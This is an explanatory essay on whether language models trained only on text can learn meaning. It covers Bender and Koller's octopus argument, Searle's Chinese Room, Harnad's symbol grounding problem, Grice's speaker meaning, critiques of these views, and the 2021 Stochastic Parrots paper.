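# What the stochastic parrot thesis claimed, and whether a language model's internal activations can test it

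## What do form, meaning and grounding mean, and what are activations?

The stochastic parrot thesis is the view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, string words together according to how words tended to combine in their training text, with no access to what the words mean. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They drew on *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper in which Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way of learning meaning.

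Researchers have found a good deal of structure inside language models, such as a record of the position on a game board in a model that had seen only lists of moves. Some take findings like this to refute the thesis, but Bender and Koller had already denied that a network's internal representations amount to meaning. The field is split. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

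### Next-token prediction and activations

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given "She cracked open the", a model might assign a probability of 20% to "door", 9% to "egg", 4% to "coconut" and almost 0% to "Wednesday" (the figures are invented). To produce text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

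In training, the model does the same task on text where the next token is already known. The developers run it over an enormous body of text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next. They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, so that it would give the actual token a slightly higher probability. Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems trained solely to predict strings, which is narrower than the way many people now use it.

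The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh each time it processes an input. A model first turns every token into a list of numbers, and then passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer calculates something from the lists and adds the result back in. Van Duijn and colleagues write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

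where $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. Part of the computation brings in information from other tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". When the last layer, $L$, has done its work, the model converts the final list into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

LN rescales the list. The table of weights $W_U$ then turns the rescaled list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

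The model therefore produces one list of numbers per token per layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers, which makes 92,160 numbers for a sentence of ten tokens. Few of them correspond to anything recognisable on their own. The number at a given position in the list is often high for several unrelated topics, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They treat these patterns as directions in a space with one dimension for each entry in the list.

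Researchers often use two tools to study activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. This check matters because a probe can pick up information that does not affect the model's output.

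### Form, reference and grounding

The form of a word is what we can observe of it. For "coconut", this could be seven letters on a page, a sound, a few bytes in a file, or hand movements in a signed language. Form also includes where the word appears in relation to other words. "Coconut" appears near "milk" and "palm", can follow "a", and often occurs in the same sort of sentence as "mango". Someone with enough English text could collect all of these facts without knowing that the word has anything to do with fruit.

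Reference is the relation between the word and the thing it picks out, in this case the hard brown fruit. Put a coconut, a mango and a piece of rope on a table and ask for the coconut: a person who knows what the word refers to, and what the thing looks like, will hand over the right object. (Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment features an octopus that has learned the patterns of English by eavesdropping on a cable and could not do this.)

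Grounding is a broader notion that covers any connection between words, or internal states, and things outside language. A child who has shaken a coconut and heard the liquid inside has such a connection. A camera system with an internal state that changes whenever a coconut comes into view has one in a weaker sense, even if the system has no word for it. We would also naturally say that a person who has never come across a coconut can refer to coconuts, because other speakers have dealt with them and passed the word on. That person's word may still be grounded in some way, but through other people.

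### The Chinese Room

Bender and Koller build on two older arguments about symbols and meaning. The first comes from the philosopher John Searle, who was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Some researchers claimed that these programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies them all only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending him questions, and the symbols he returns are answers as good as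 a native speaker's. He would be doing everything the computer does, yet he would understand nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form (syntax) and understanding requires their meaning (semantics).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the core of Searle's argument in three steps. If the view he attacked is true, there is a program that makes anything running it understand Chinese; Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese; so the view is false. A common objection, the systems reply, accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk outdoors, and still not know the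 Chinese word for a hamburger. Several philosophers object that if memorising the rules produced a second mind in the same head, we could not infer from the first mind's ignorance whether the second understood Chinese.

Another objection puts the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have causal links to the world. Searle replied that some of the symbols reaching the man would now come from the camera, but he would not know that, and they would still mean nothing to him. Searle also set no limit on how complex the program could be. He gave the same answer even for a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain.

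Searle's argument is therefore about whether running a program can produce understanding, however the program was built. Bender and Koller instead ask what a system can learn from its training data. They point out that even the process of building the systems they discuss uses only form. They accept that a system might learn meaning if its data contained more than form, so adding a camera could make a difference on their account, but not on Searle's.

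### The symbol grounding problem

The other argument comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which considers systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based on the symbols' arbitrary shapes. People can interpret such symbols as standing for things. Harnad asked how that interpretation could be intrinsic to the system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as it is with the words in a printed book. He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each unfamiliar string leads her only to other unfamiliar strings, so she never learns what any of them means. The task is very hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers and decipherers of ancient scripts do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world.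 Harnad thought it was impossible to learn a *first* language this way, and he added in a note that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help.

Harnad's proposed solution was to connect some words directly to perception and the rest through descriptions that use those words. Suppose a learner has seen enough horses to tell them from mules and donkeys, and has learned to recognise stripes in the same way. The names "horse" and "stripes" are then grounded. If she is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can in principle identify a zebra the first time she sees one. "Zebra" is then grounded too, through "horse" and "stripes", even though the description consists only of symbols. Harnad suggested that neural networks, which are good at learning patterns, could link the names to sensory input.

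Because of that suggestion, it is not obvious how his problem applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad was concerned only with symbolic AI, the tradition of hand-written rules and symbols, whereas Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. Harnad even listed freedom from the grounding problem among the advantages of neural networks, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. But the networks in his proposal took in images of horses. A text-only language model is a neural network with an input much like the one in his note, a whole literature and nothing else, and his paper does not discuss that combination. Bender and Koller argue that anyone or anything learning a language has to solve the problem, whatever the type of machine.

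### Speaker meaning

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning involves a speaker who wants something, as well as words and things. It draws on the work of the British philosopher Paul Grice, whom they cite.

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) begins with two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on the skin mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. The rings also differ from the spots in that someone, the conductor, means something by them. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and that of the rings nonnatural, and he wanted to know what nonnatural meaning consists in.

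A speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in a hearer by means of the hearer's recognition of that intention. Intending to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to draw a conclusion, but he does not mean anything by the handkerchief. Wanting the audience to notice the intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and presumably wants her to see that he wants this, but the head is enough to convince her. Grice explained what these cases lack by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show Mr X a photograph of his wife in a compromising situation, he will believe what he sees whether or not he thinks I meant to inform him. The effect of a drawing of the same scene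 depends on whether he thinks I am telling him something or just doodling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates this with an oncoming driver who flashes her lights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to treat that recognition as part of your reason for believing it. Grice added that the recognition has to give the hearer a reason and not merely trigger a reaction. If a man blushed involuntarily whenever he recognised a certain grunt as a request to blush, the grunt would still not mean anything. Grice did not suppose that people consciously plan everything they say.

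What a speaker means can be quite different from what her words mean. Suppose someone under a palm tree shouts "Coconut!" She means that her companion should get out of the way, but the word's standing meaning, which is its conventional meaning across all its uses, is the same as on a shopping list. Grice thought that what a speaker means is more basic than standing meaning. In 1957 he tentatively proposed to explain standing meaning through what people generally intend by an expression, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1968 account no longer relied on intentions alone.

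Bender and Koller use the term communicative intent for what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, and they hold that such intents are about something outside language. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers can evoke with them. The companion under the palm tree has to infer the speaker's intent from the standing meaning of "coconut", the tree overhead, and a guess about why anyone would be shouting.

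## Why did Bender and Koller say that meaning cannot be learned from form?

In the autumn of 2018 Google released BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of reading and inference, and researchers soon began to write that such models "understood" text. Bender (2024), in *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, recalls that "interminable Twitter arguments" followed, and then her paper with Koller. Bender and Koller thought these researchers had confused form with meaning. They wrote that training a system to predict strings "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", whatever the type of model or amount of text.

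### Two relations

Bender and Koller put their definition of meaning in set notation, with $E$ for the expressions of a language and $I$ for communicative intents:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

$M$ is a set of pairs $(e, i)$, each made up of an expression and an intent that it can evoke. Standing meaning gets a relation of its own, with $S$ for the set of standing meanings:

$$C \subseteq E \times S$$

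Understanding an expression means retrieving $i$ given $e$. In the slides for their conference talk, Bender and Koller add that the hearer does this "in a context". Bender reused the slides for a 2023 University of Washington lecture, *Neural language models*.

One of their own examples is "Open the window!" The expression $e$ is the string of letters. Its standing meaning $s$ is roughly a request that the hearer open some window, and which window depends on the situation. The pair $(e, s)$ belongs to $C$ and stays the same wherever English speakers use the sentence. Suppose Priya has burned the toast and calls this out to Tom. Her intent, $i_1$, is that Tom open the window above the sink to let the smoke out. The next day she says the same words as Tom drives up to a toll booth, and her intent, $i_2$, is that he wind down the window next to him. Both $(e, i_1)$ and $(e, i_2)$ belong to $M$.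 So does $(e', i_1)$, where $e'$ is "It's a bit smoky in here".

So Tom can't tell what Priya wants from $M$ alone. He gets from $e$ to $s$ because he knows English, and from $s$ to $i_1$ because he can see the smoke and guess what Priya is thinking. Priya goes the other way, starting with an intent and picking an expression whose standing meaning suits it in that kitchen. Bender and Koller borrow a more extreme example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the person has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat flap.

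Both relations lead out of language. Intents can be about windows and smoke, about abstract things such as bank accounts, or about a world that the speaker has made up. Bender and Koller do not choose between theories of standing meaning, but they do require that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. This rules out a diagram of which word plays which role in a sentence. A system could perhaps learn to draw such diagrams from text alone, but Bender and Koller regard them as a kind of deep syntax. (They deny that a network's internal representations are standing meanings for the same reason.)

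### The argument step by step

The paper does not number its premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Meaning is the relation $M$ between expressions and communicative intents. It works by way of $C$, and both relations connect expressions to things outside language. (This is a definition.)
2. The training data of a language model consists only of form. (This is about training data.)
3. Data that consists only of form does not contain enough signal for a system to learn $M$ or $C$. (This is about learnability.)
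4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The premise about training data is close to true by stipulation, because Bender and Koller use the term "language model" so narrowly. Their definition of meaning is open to dispute. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reaches a conclusion more favourable to the models if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, as well as reference. But someone who accepts the definition still needs a reason to accept the learnability premise, and most of Bender and Koller's thought experiments are meant to support it.

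Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive test" of its conversation. This further assumes that no system could pass every such test without having learned meaning. They believe this because people constantly come up with new intents, so a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. That is a good reason to doubt that memorising would work, but it does not rule out a system that generalises from the text it has seen to new sentences.

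### The octopus test

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics. Over time he learns to predict B's replies and notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. Bender and Koller ask whether A will notice.

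At first A makes small talk. In the slides, she remarks on a pretty sunset and gets the reply that it reminds B of lava lamps. Bender and Koller think O could sustain this kind of conversation, because small talk is mainly social and the replies only have to be coherent. Success at this stage is therefore not evidence that O has learned meaning.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had the materials. He may have noticed that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar-looking messages about mangos and nails, so he sends the same reply, which may well satisfy A. Bender and Koller use this stage to show how much the reader contributes to communication. A assumes that whoever writes English sentences means something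 by them, so she reads into the reply an intent that O never had.

Finally, a bear attacks. A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Stock replies won't work here, because a useful answer has to connect the words to actual sticks and an actual bear. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test at this point if A lived long enough to notice, but the bear eats her first.

The bear example doesn't clearly test whether O has learned meaning. Bender and Koller themselves say that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, so O could fail because he lacks those. At the conference, some people asked what would happen if B had never heard of bears, and others pointed out that real friends also give vague and useless advice. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the paper and the conference discussion, replies that the story is meant to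 illustrate the argument rather than to test O. Bender and Koller infer that O would fail from the premise that he has not learned meaning, rather than the other way round. Bender likewise said in the discussion that what mattered was what O's input lacked, not whether he could fool A.

That is a fair defence of the main argument, but not of the prediction. Bender and Koller write that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can ground it, and Koller agreed in the discussion that unrestricted conversation would in the end expose a learner that had only seen form. Michael points out that this is a weak empirical claim. It requires only that the system fail *some* test at some point, so no list of passed tests could refute it.

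### Java code and unconnected photos

Bender and Koller also propose two narrower thought experiments that don't require creativity or danger. In one, we train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs for any program. We then give it a program and ask for the result of running it. Bender and Koller chose a programming language because its designers try to make it unambiguous, which leaves little difference between what a program means by convention and what it means on a particular occasion. They take the meaning of a Java program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs.

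In the other experiment, the model gets large collections of English text and photos, but no information about which text goes with which photo. We then show it a picture of some dogs and ask how many of them are jumping. Or we tell it that Kim looked at the picture and said "What a cute dog!", and ask it to mark the part of the picture that is cute.

Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous, but they are interested in why. A system that had learned the meaning of Java could run Java programs, and one that had learned English could answer questions about things in a picture. These models can't, because their training data left something out. The photo case shows the missing part especially clearly, since the model has plenty of expressions and plenty of images of things and lacks only the links between them.

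### How children learn words

Children seem to pick up language just by listening, and some people take this as a reason to think that language models might learn meaning. Bender and Koller answer with research on language acquisition. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl reported in 2007 that infants growing up with English learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

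The key factor seems to be joint attention, where child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In 1986, Michael Tomasello and Michael Jeffrey Farrar found that toddlers had larger vocabularies if their caregivers named whatever the child was already attending to. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff found that babies who followed an adult's gaze more while vocalising at 10 to 11 months tended to understand more words seven or eight months later.

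This evidence refutes the claim that children learn from form alone, but it is weaker support for the claim that we should not expect machines to do so either. The Mandarin study is about speech sounds, which belong to form. Infants could not learn even those from a recording, whereas language models learn a great deal about form without interaction, so a child's failure is a poor guide to what a machine can do. Television also isn't pure form, since it shows the things that people talk about. If the Dutch example applies to learning in general, it implies that pictures without interaction are not enough. But Bender and Koller do not hold machines to that standard, since they accept that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photos.

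### Labels, unit tests and translation

Bender and Koller end the paper by answering objections, and they concede something in several of the answers. One answer concerns datasets in which people have labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, as "Tom opened the sink window" entails "Tom opened a window". Bender and Koller agree that a sufficiently sophisticated model might learn some aspects of meaning from such data, because the labels specify a relation that goes beyond form. They are less sure about "tl;dr", which internet users put before a summary, and which researchers have added to a text to make a language model summarise it. They accept that the resulting system could be described either as finding summaries without understanding the text, or as having received a signal that is more than form.

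But "entailed" and "tl;dr" are themselves strings. A label counts as more than form only because a person has decided what it stands for. The people who typed "tl;dr" on web forums had also decided what it stood for, and their posts are in the ordinary training text.

The same problem comes up with Java. Much of the code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which a programmer writes down what a piece of code should return. For example, `assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5)` means that `add`, given 2 and 3, should return 5. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They say such a learner would have "partial grounding". In their slides, they stipulate that the model does not understand what unit tests mean.

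Michael doubts that the developer has to do anything. A model predicting what follows `assertEquals(add(2, 3),` has to come up with 5, so predicting the next token already involves working out what code does. Michael adds that programmers may pick biased test cases, and a learner might then be unable to separate the bias from what Java does.

A mathematical result points in the same direction. According to *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), William Merrill and colleagues had proved that a system can emulate the meaning of a "strongly transparent" language, one whose expressions have the same value in every context, if it can consult a source that tells it which expressions are equal in value. The 2022 paper found that language models could also do this in practice. English is not strongly transparent, since "the window" refers to one window in a kitchen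 and another at a toll booth. Java also has the advantage that a program's outputs can appear in the training text as numerals and strings, whereas a physical object such as a coconut cannot.

Bender and Koller's answer about translation concedes the most. In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They answer that accurate translation would then turn out not to require understanding. That is consistent, since both languages are form and neither connects to the world. But it weakens the case for the learnability premise. The systems learned which expressions in one collection go with which in the other, although their data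 contained no such pairs, and the photo experiment relied on the assumption that no one could do this. It is an empirical question whether English text and a pile of photos share enough structure for the same method to work.

### Does the conclusion follow from the definition alone?

Bender has called it a "category error" to say that a system that has seen only form understands meaning, which suggests that the definition of meaning settles the question. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) finds the proof "straightforward and convincing" on some mainstream definitions of meaning, though not on all. If meaning is a relation between language and an external reality, then a system that deals with the world only through language has no access to it.

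But an argument that holds because of how it defines meaning predicts very little. Bowman imagines a translation system that has a rich internal model of the world and consults it to interpret each sentence. If the system built that model from language alone, then on this definition it still translates without reference to meaning. So the argument gives no reason to expect the system to do badly at translation or any other task carried out entirely in text. Bowman complains that researchers nonetheless cite the paper as if it had exposed a flaw in the performance of particular models. One group used it to motivate a new training technique under which the model still learned from form alone.

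The definition alone does not show that meaning can't be learned from form. If meaning relates expressions to intents and the training data contains only expressions, then the meaning is not in the data, but a learner might still be able to work it out, because learners often work out things that their data leaves out. Michael gives the example of a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects what we observe.

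Imagine a café's ledger that records, for each day, only whether "item 1" or "item 2" sold better. An accountant abroad fits a hidden Markov model to it. She may discover that there are two sorts of day, that they come in runs, and which sort most days in the ledger belonged to. She could not tell that one sort is warm and the other cold, but a weather report for a single week would let her label the entire ledger. (She has to assume from the start that the ledger has this kind of structure. Michael calls that a very strong assumption.)

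Bender and Koller could reply that the accountant lacks exactly what they call meaning, because she has found a pattern but does not know what it is a pattern of. The learnability premise is plausible if learning meaning requires learning the complete link from expressions to the world. If learning part of that link is enough, the ledger is a counterexample to the general principle that one cannot learn about what the data omits. The reply also assumes that a pattern can't itself supply the link. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if causal or informational connections are the only kind of grounding, which some philosophers deny.

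### Does form carry information about meaning?

A system can lack access to meaning and still have information about it. Most of what Bender and Koller write is compatible with this. They say that whatever O learned reflects the intents of A and B, and that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning" in the way that syntax captures something about meaning. Bender also grants that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, but insists that this is nothing like understanding. *Learning Meaning in NLP*, a newsletter item about the 2018 Twitter debate, had argued that language modelling gives "a non-zero signal" for learning meaning, and there is no disagreement on that narrow point. In one place, however, Bender and Koller make a much stronger claim, which their thought experiments don't establish. They write that, to a system that has not acquired $C$ and has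 no sign of the speaker's intent, an English sentence does not include "any information about what language-external entities the speaker might be referring to".

How much information is there? Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, treat this as a problem in information theory, where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. They split the uncertainty that remains once someone has read the words:

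$$H(\text{intent} \mid \text{words}) = H(\text{intent} \mid \text{words, context}) + \mathrm{MI}(\text{intent};\ \text{context} \mid \text{words})$$

The first term on the right is what remains unclear to a listener who knows the context, and the second is what the context adds beyond the words.

Suppose that Priya's house has four windows and that she is equally likely to want any one of them opened or closed. She then has eight possible intents, which amounts to three bits of uncertainty. The words "Open the window!" rule out half of the intents, so they provide one bit. Tom gets the other two bits from seeing the smoke and where Priya is looking.

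Cheng and Cotterell then prove a limit on $p$, the probability of guessing the intent correctly from the words alone. With $N$ possible intents, and $H_2(p)$ for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right,

$$p \leq 1 - \frac{H(\text{intent} \mid \text{words}) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(N - 1)}$$

The limit for Priya's house is about 63%. The best anyone can do is 25%, because four windows remain equally likely, so the limit can be quite loose. The limit holds for any representation of the words, including the activations of a model trained on infinite text.

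This result supports Bender and Koller in one respect, since no amount of text can replace information that only the context provides. But a fluent English speaker who found "Open the window!" on a slip of paper would face the same limit. The result is about the last step, from standing meaning to intent, and leaves open whether a system could learn standing meanings from text. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model can often read that.

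Michael approaches the question by imagining another octopus, O, who has worked out from the cable where every colour word lies on scales such as light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O doesn't know what "light" or "warm" mean, so he follows the cable to the surface and asks A to show him an example of each extreme. He can then use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael says that O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

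Bender accepted much of this in the conference discussion. She wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, and that anyone who gets a "toe hold" somewhere can in principle combine it with the structure and get a long way. Michael takes this to change the argument, which would now show that *some* necessary part of meaning has to come from outside the text, not that a system can learn no meaning from text. The necessary part might be small. Bender and Koller could reject the description of O, because by their definition he understands nothing underwater, where he can't yet retrieve any intent. But they would then have to say that a few minutes on the beach taught him the meaning of every colour word, which largely discounts his years of listening to the cable.

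### What does the learner bring with it?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests that a toehold could come from the learner's preferences among theories rather than from the data. Astronomers watched lights move across the sky long before they knew why the lights moved. They could make a wrong theory fit by adding epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones, but this made the theory more complicated. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory when all else is equal, helped them choose better theories. An octopus might likewise consider every possible theory of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why this would be impossible, and adds that language models have since learned to do arithmetic, which Bender and Koller had expected to be beyond them.

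The analogy is weak in one respect, because astronomers could see the lights that their theories were about, while the octopus sees only what A and B write about their islands. Guerzhoy raises the same gap in a set of teaching questions. In one, Guerzhoy asks how the octopus might use the tides, which he can feel, to find the words for tides. Guerzhoy calls this "cheating" in another, and then asks students whether a constant such as π in the messages could play a similar role without any shared experience. It might, but the octopus would already have to know about circles.

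Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, offers a thought experiment that works as a reply. You are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food, but no one to talk to. Someone has removed every book that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. Could you learn Thai? You might notice short sequences that keep recurring and guess that they are grammatical words. You might look for an obvious translation of a book you know well. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

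The familiar book also shows how much a learner might gain from a little outside information. You know what that book is about from memory, not from anything in the library. Once you have matched the story you remember to the Thai text, you can work out the rest from the text alone. A language model has no such memories when its training begins, but Michael points out that every learning system has some built-in bias about which patterns to look for. If a bias of this kind counts as grounding, as Bender and Koller suggest when they discuss unit tests, then no real system learns from form alone, and their conclusion is true but doesn't apply to any real system. If it doesn't count, they need to show that no bias, however helpful, could get a learner from form to meaning, and they don't try to show this.

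Bender and Koller could distinguish general preferences, such as a liking for simple theories, from specific knowledge of what certain marks stand for, and count only the specific knowledge as grounding. This fits most of what they write. But it leaves them with a claim about how much a learner with general preferences can learn from a great deal of text, and reasoning alone can't settle that.

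## What did the 2021 paper say when it called a language model a stochastic parrot?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the risks of building ever larger language models. The parrot passage is one five-sentence paragraph in about ten pages of text. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which summarises a draft, uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" only when it gives the paper's title.

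Bender and colleagues begin with the energy and money that training takes. They ask whether people in the Maldives, which will probably be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They then turn to the training text. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset threw out every web page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which probably removed a good deal of writing by LGBTQ people. Developers can't look for such problems in a collection too large to document, so the paper recommends collecting only as much text as they can document. The rest of the paper covers wasted research effort and the harm that synthetic text can do,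 from racist abuse to extremist propaganda.

Gebru left Google in December 2020 during a dispute over the paper. She says the company fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google fired Mitchell the following February, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies, as Kahn reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021).

### Down the garden path

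Bender and colleagues first discussed meaning in section 5, "Down the Garden Path". At the time, much of the field was testing how well BERT and its successors understood language. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three major conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. They doubted that this work was bringing anyone closer to machines that understand language, because in their view "no actual language understanding is taking place" when a language model does well on such a test.

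The paper supports this partly with earlier experiments, in which researchers altered test questions so that models could no longer use accidental clues. For example, if the right answers in a test contain "not" more often than the wrong ones, a model can score well by picking answers with "not" in them. Its score will drop once someone balances the answers. Such a drop shows that a particular model took a shortcut on a particular test, but it can't show that no language model understands anything, since the next model might score just as well on the balanced test.

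The general claim therefore depends on the 2020 argument. Bender and colleagues summarize it by saying that languages pair form with meaning, but the training data for language models "is only form", so the models "do not have access to meaning".

They add an older criticism by Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist who wrote in 2004 about n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. She argued that people who apply language models to other tasks often assume, without saying so, that

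$$\mathrm{MI}(\text{input};\ \text{meaning} \mid \text{output}) = 0$$

where MI is the information that one thing carries about another. If the task is to summarise an article, this says that once you have read the summary, the article can tell you nothing more about the meaning, which is false of almost any summary. Bender and colleagues think the criticism still applies to newer models. But it is a criticism of how researchers justify their methods. A model could have all sorts of structure inside it while the people using it had no good theory of why it worked.

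### The parrot passage

Section 6.1, "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder", begins with how good synthetic text had become. N-gram models usually use five or fewer words of context. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3, use far more and can stay on topic for paragraphs. In one example, two researchers studying extremism got GPT-3 to produce questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, including a long, orderly biography of its leader.

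Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly" coherent. They draw on research by Herbert Clark and others on how people in conversation rely on shared knowledge, have communicative intents and keep track of what the other person is thinking. We use the same abilities when we read something by a stranger. Suppose you find a note on the kitchen table that says "Back at six. Soup in the fridge." You conclude that someone who lives there will be home this evening and is offering you soup, although the note doesn't say either. You would conclude the same if a program had printed those words at random, even though nobody would be coming home or offering you soup.

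In the parrot passage, which follows, Bender and colleagues first deny that a language model's text is grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of what the reader is thinking. They then explain why readers feel otherwise, and end by describing a system that is "haphazardly stitching together" forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". These claims are about different things, and some get more support than others. The table also includes section 5's claim about training data and the claim about accountability, which they make in a footnote to the passage and again later in the paper.

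| Claim | What it concerns | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain only form | Training history | Follows from how the paper defines a language model |
| The text is not grounded in communicative intent | Internal workings, and relation to the world, because intents are about things outside language | The training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and the machine can't do so |
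| The text is not grounded in any model of the world | Internal workings or relation to the world, depending on the reading | No separate argument |
| The text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind | Internal workings, and relation to an actual reader | The same as for communicative intent |
| The system stitches together observed sequences by probability | Internal workings and training history | The task of predicting strings |
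| It does so without reference to meaning | Relation to the world | The 2020 argument |
| The reader supplies the coherence | The text's social standing, in the sense of how people receive it | Research on conversation and on how people treat computers |
| Nobody is accountable for the text | Social standing | An observation about how people use such systems |

Bender and colleagues use the point about sharing thoughts to justify all three denials of grounding. It has some force for intent and for a model of the reader's state of mind, because a speaker needs both to share a thought. It has little to do with a model of the world, since a weather simulation contains a model of the atmosphere without sharing thoughts with anyone.

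Even for communicative intent, the argument goes from what the data left out to what the system lacks. Learners can sometimes work out things that their data omit, so this step needs the 2020 argument's premise about what can be learned from the data. Adding that the machine can't share thoughts doesn't help, because that is close to what the argument is supposed to establish.

### "Any model of the world"

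The claim about a model of the world has at least two readings. Suppose a language model is trained only on lists of a town's bus stops, in route order. Bender and colleagues might mean that nothing inside such a system resembles a map, and that it contains only a record of which names tend to follow which. Or they might accept that its activations could contain something like a map, with neighbouring stops close together, but deny that anything connects this map to the actual streets. The map would fit another town equally well if its bus network had exactly the same shape.

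Researchers could refute the claim that no map exists by finding one in the activations. Finding one would do very little to refute the claim that the map isn't tied to the town, because we would still need to know what makes something a map *of* one place rather than another. That may depend on how the map came about or how someone uses it, and researchers can't see either in the activations alone.

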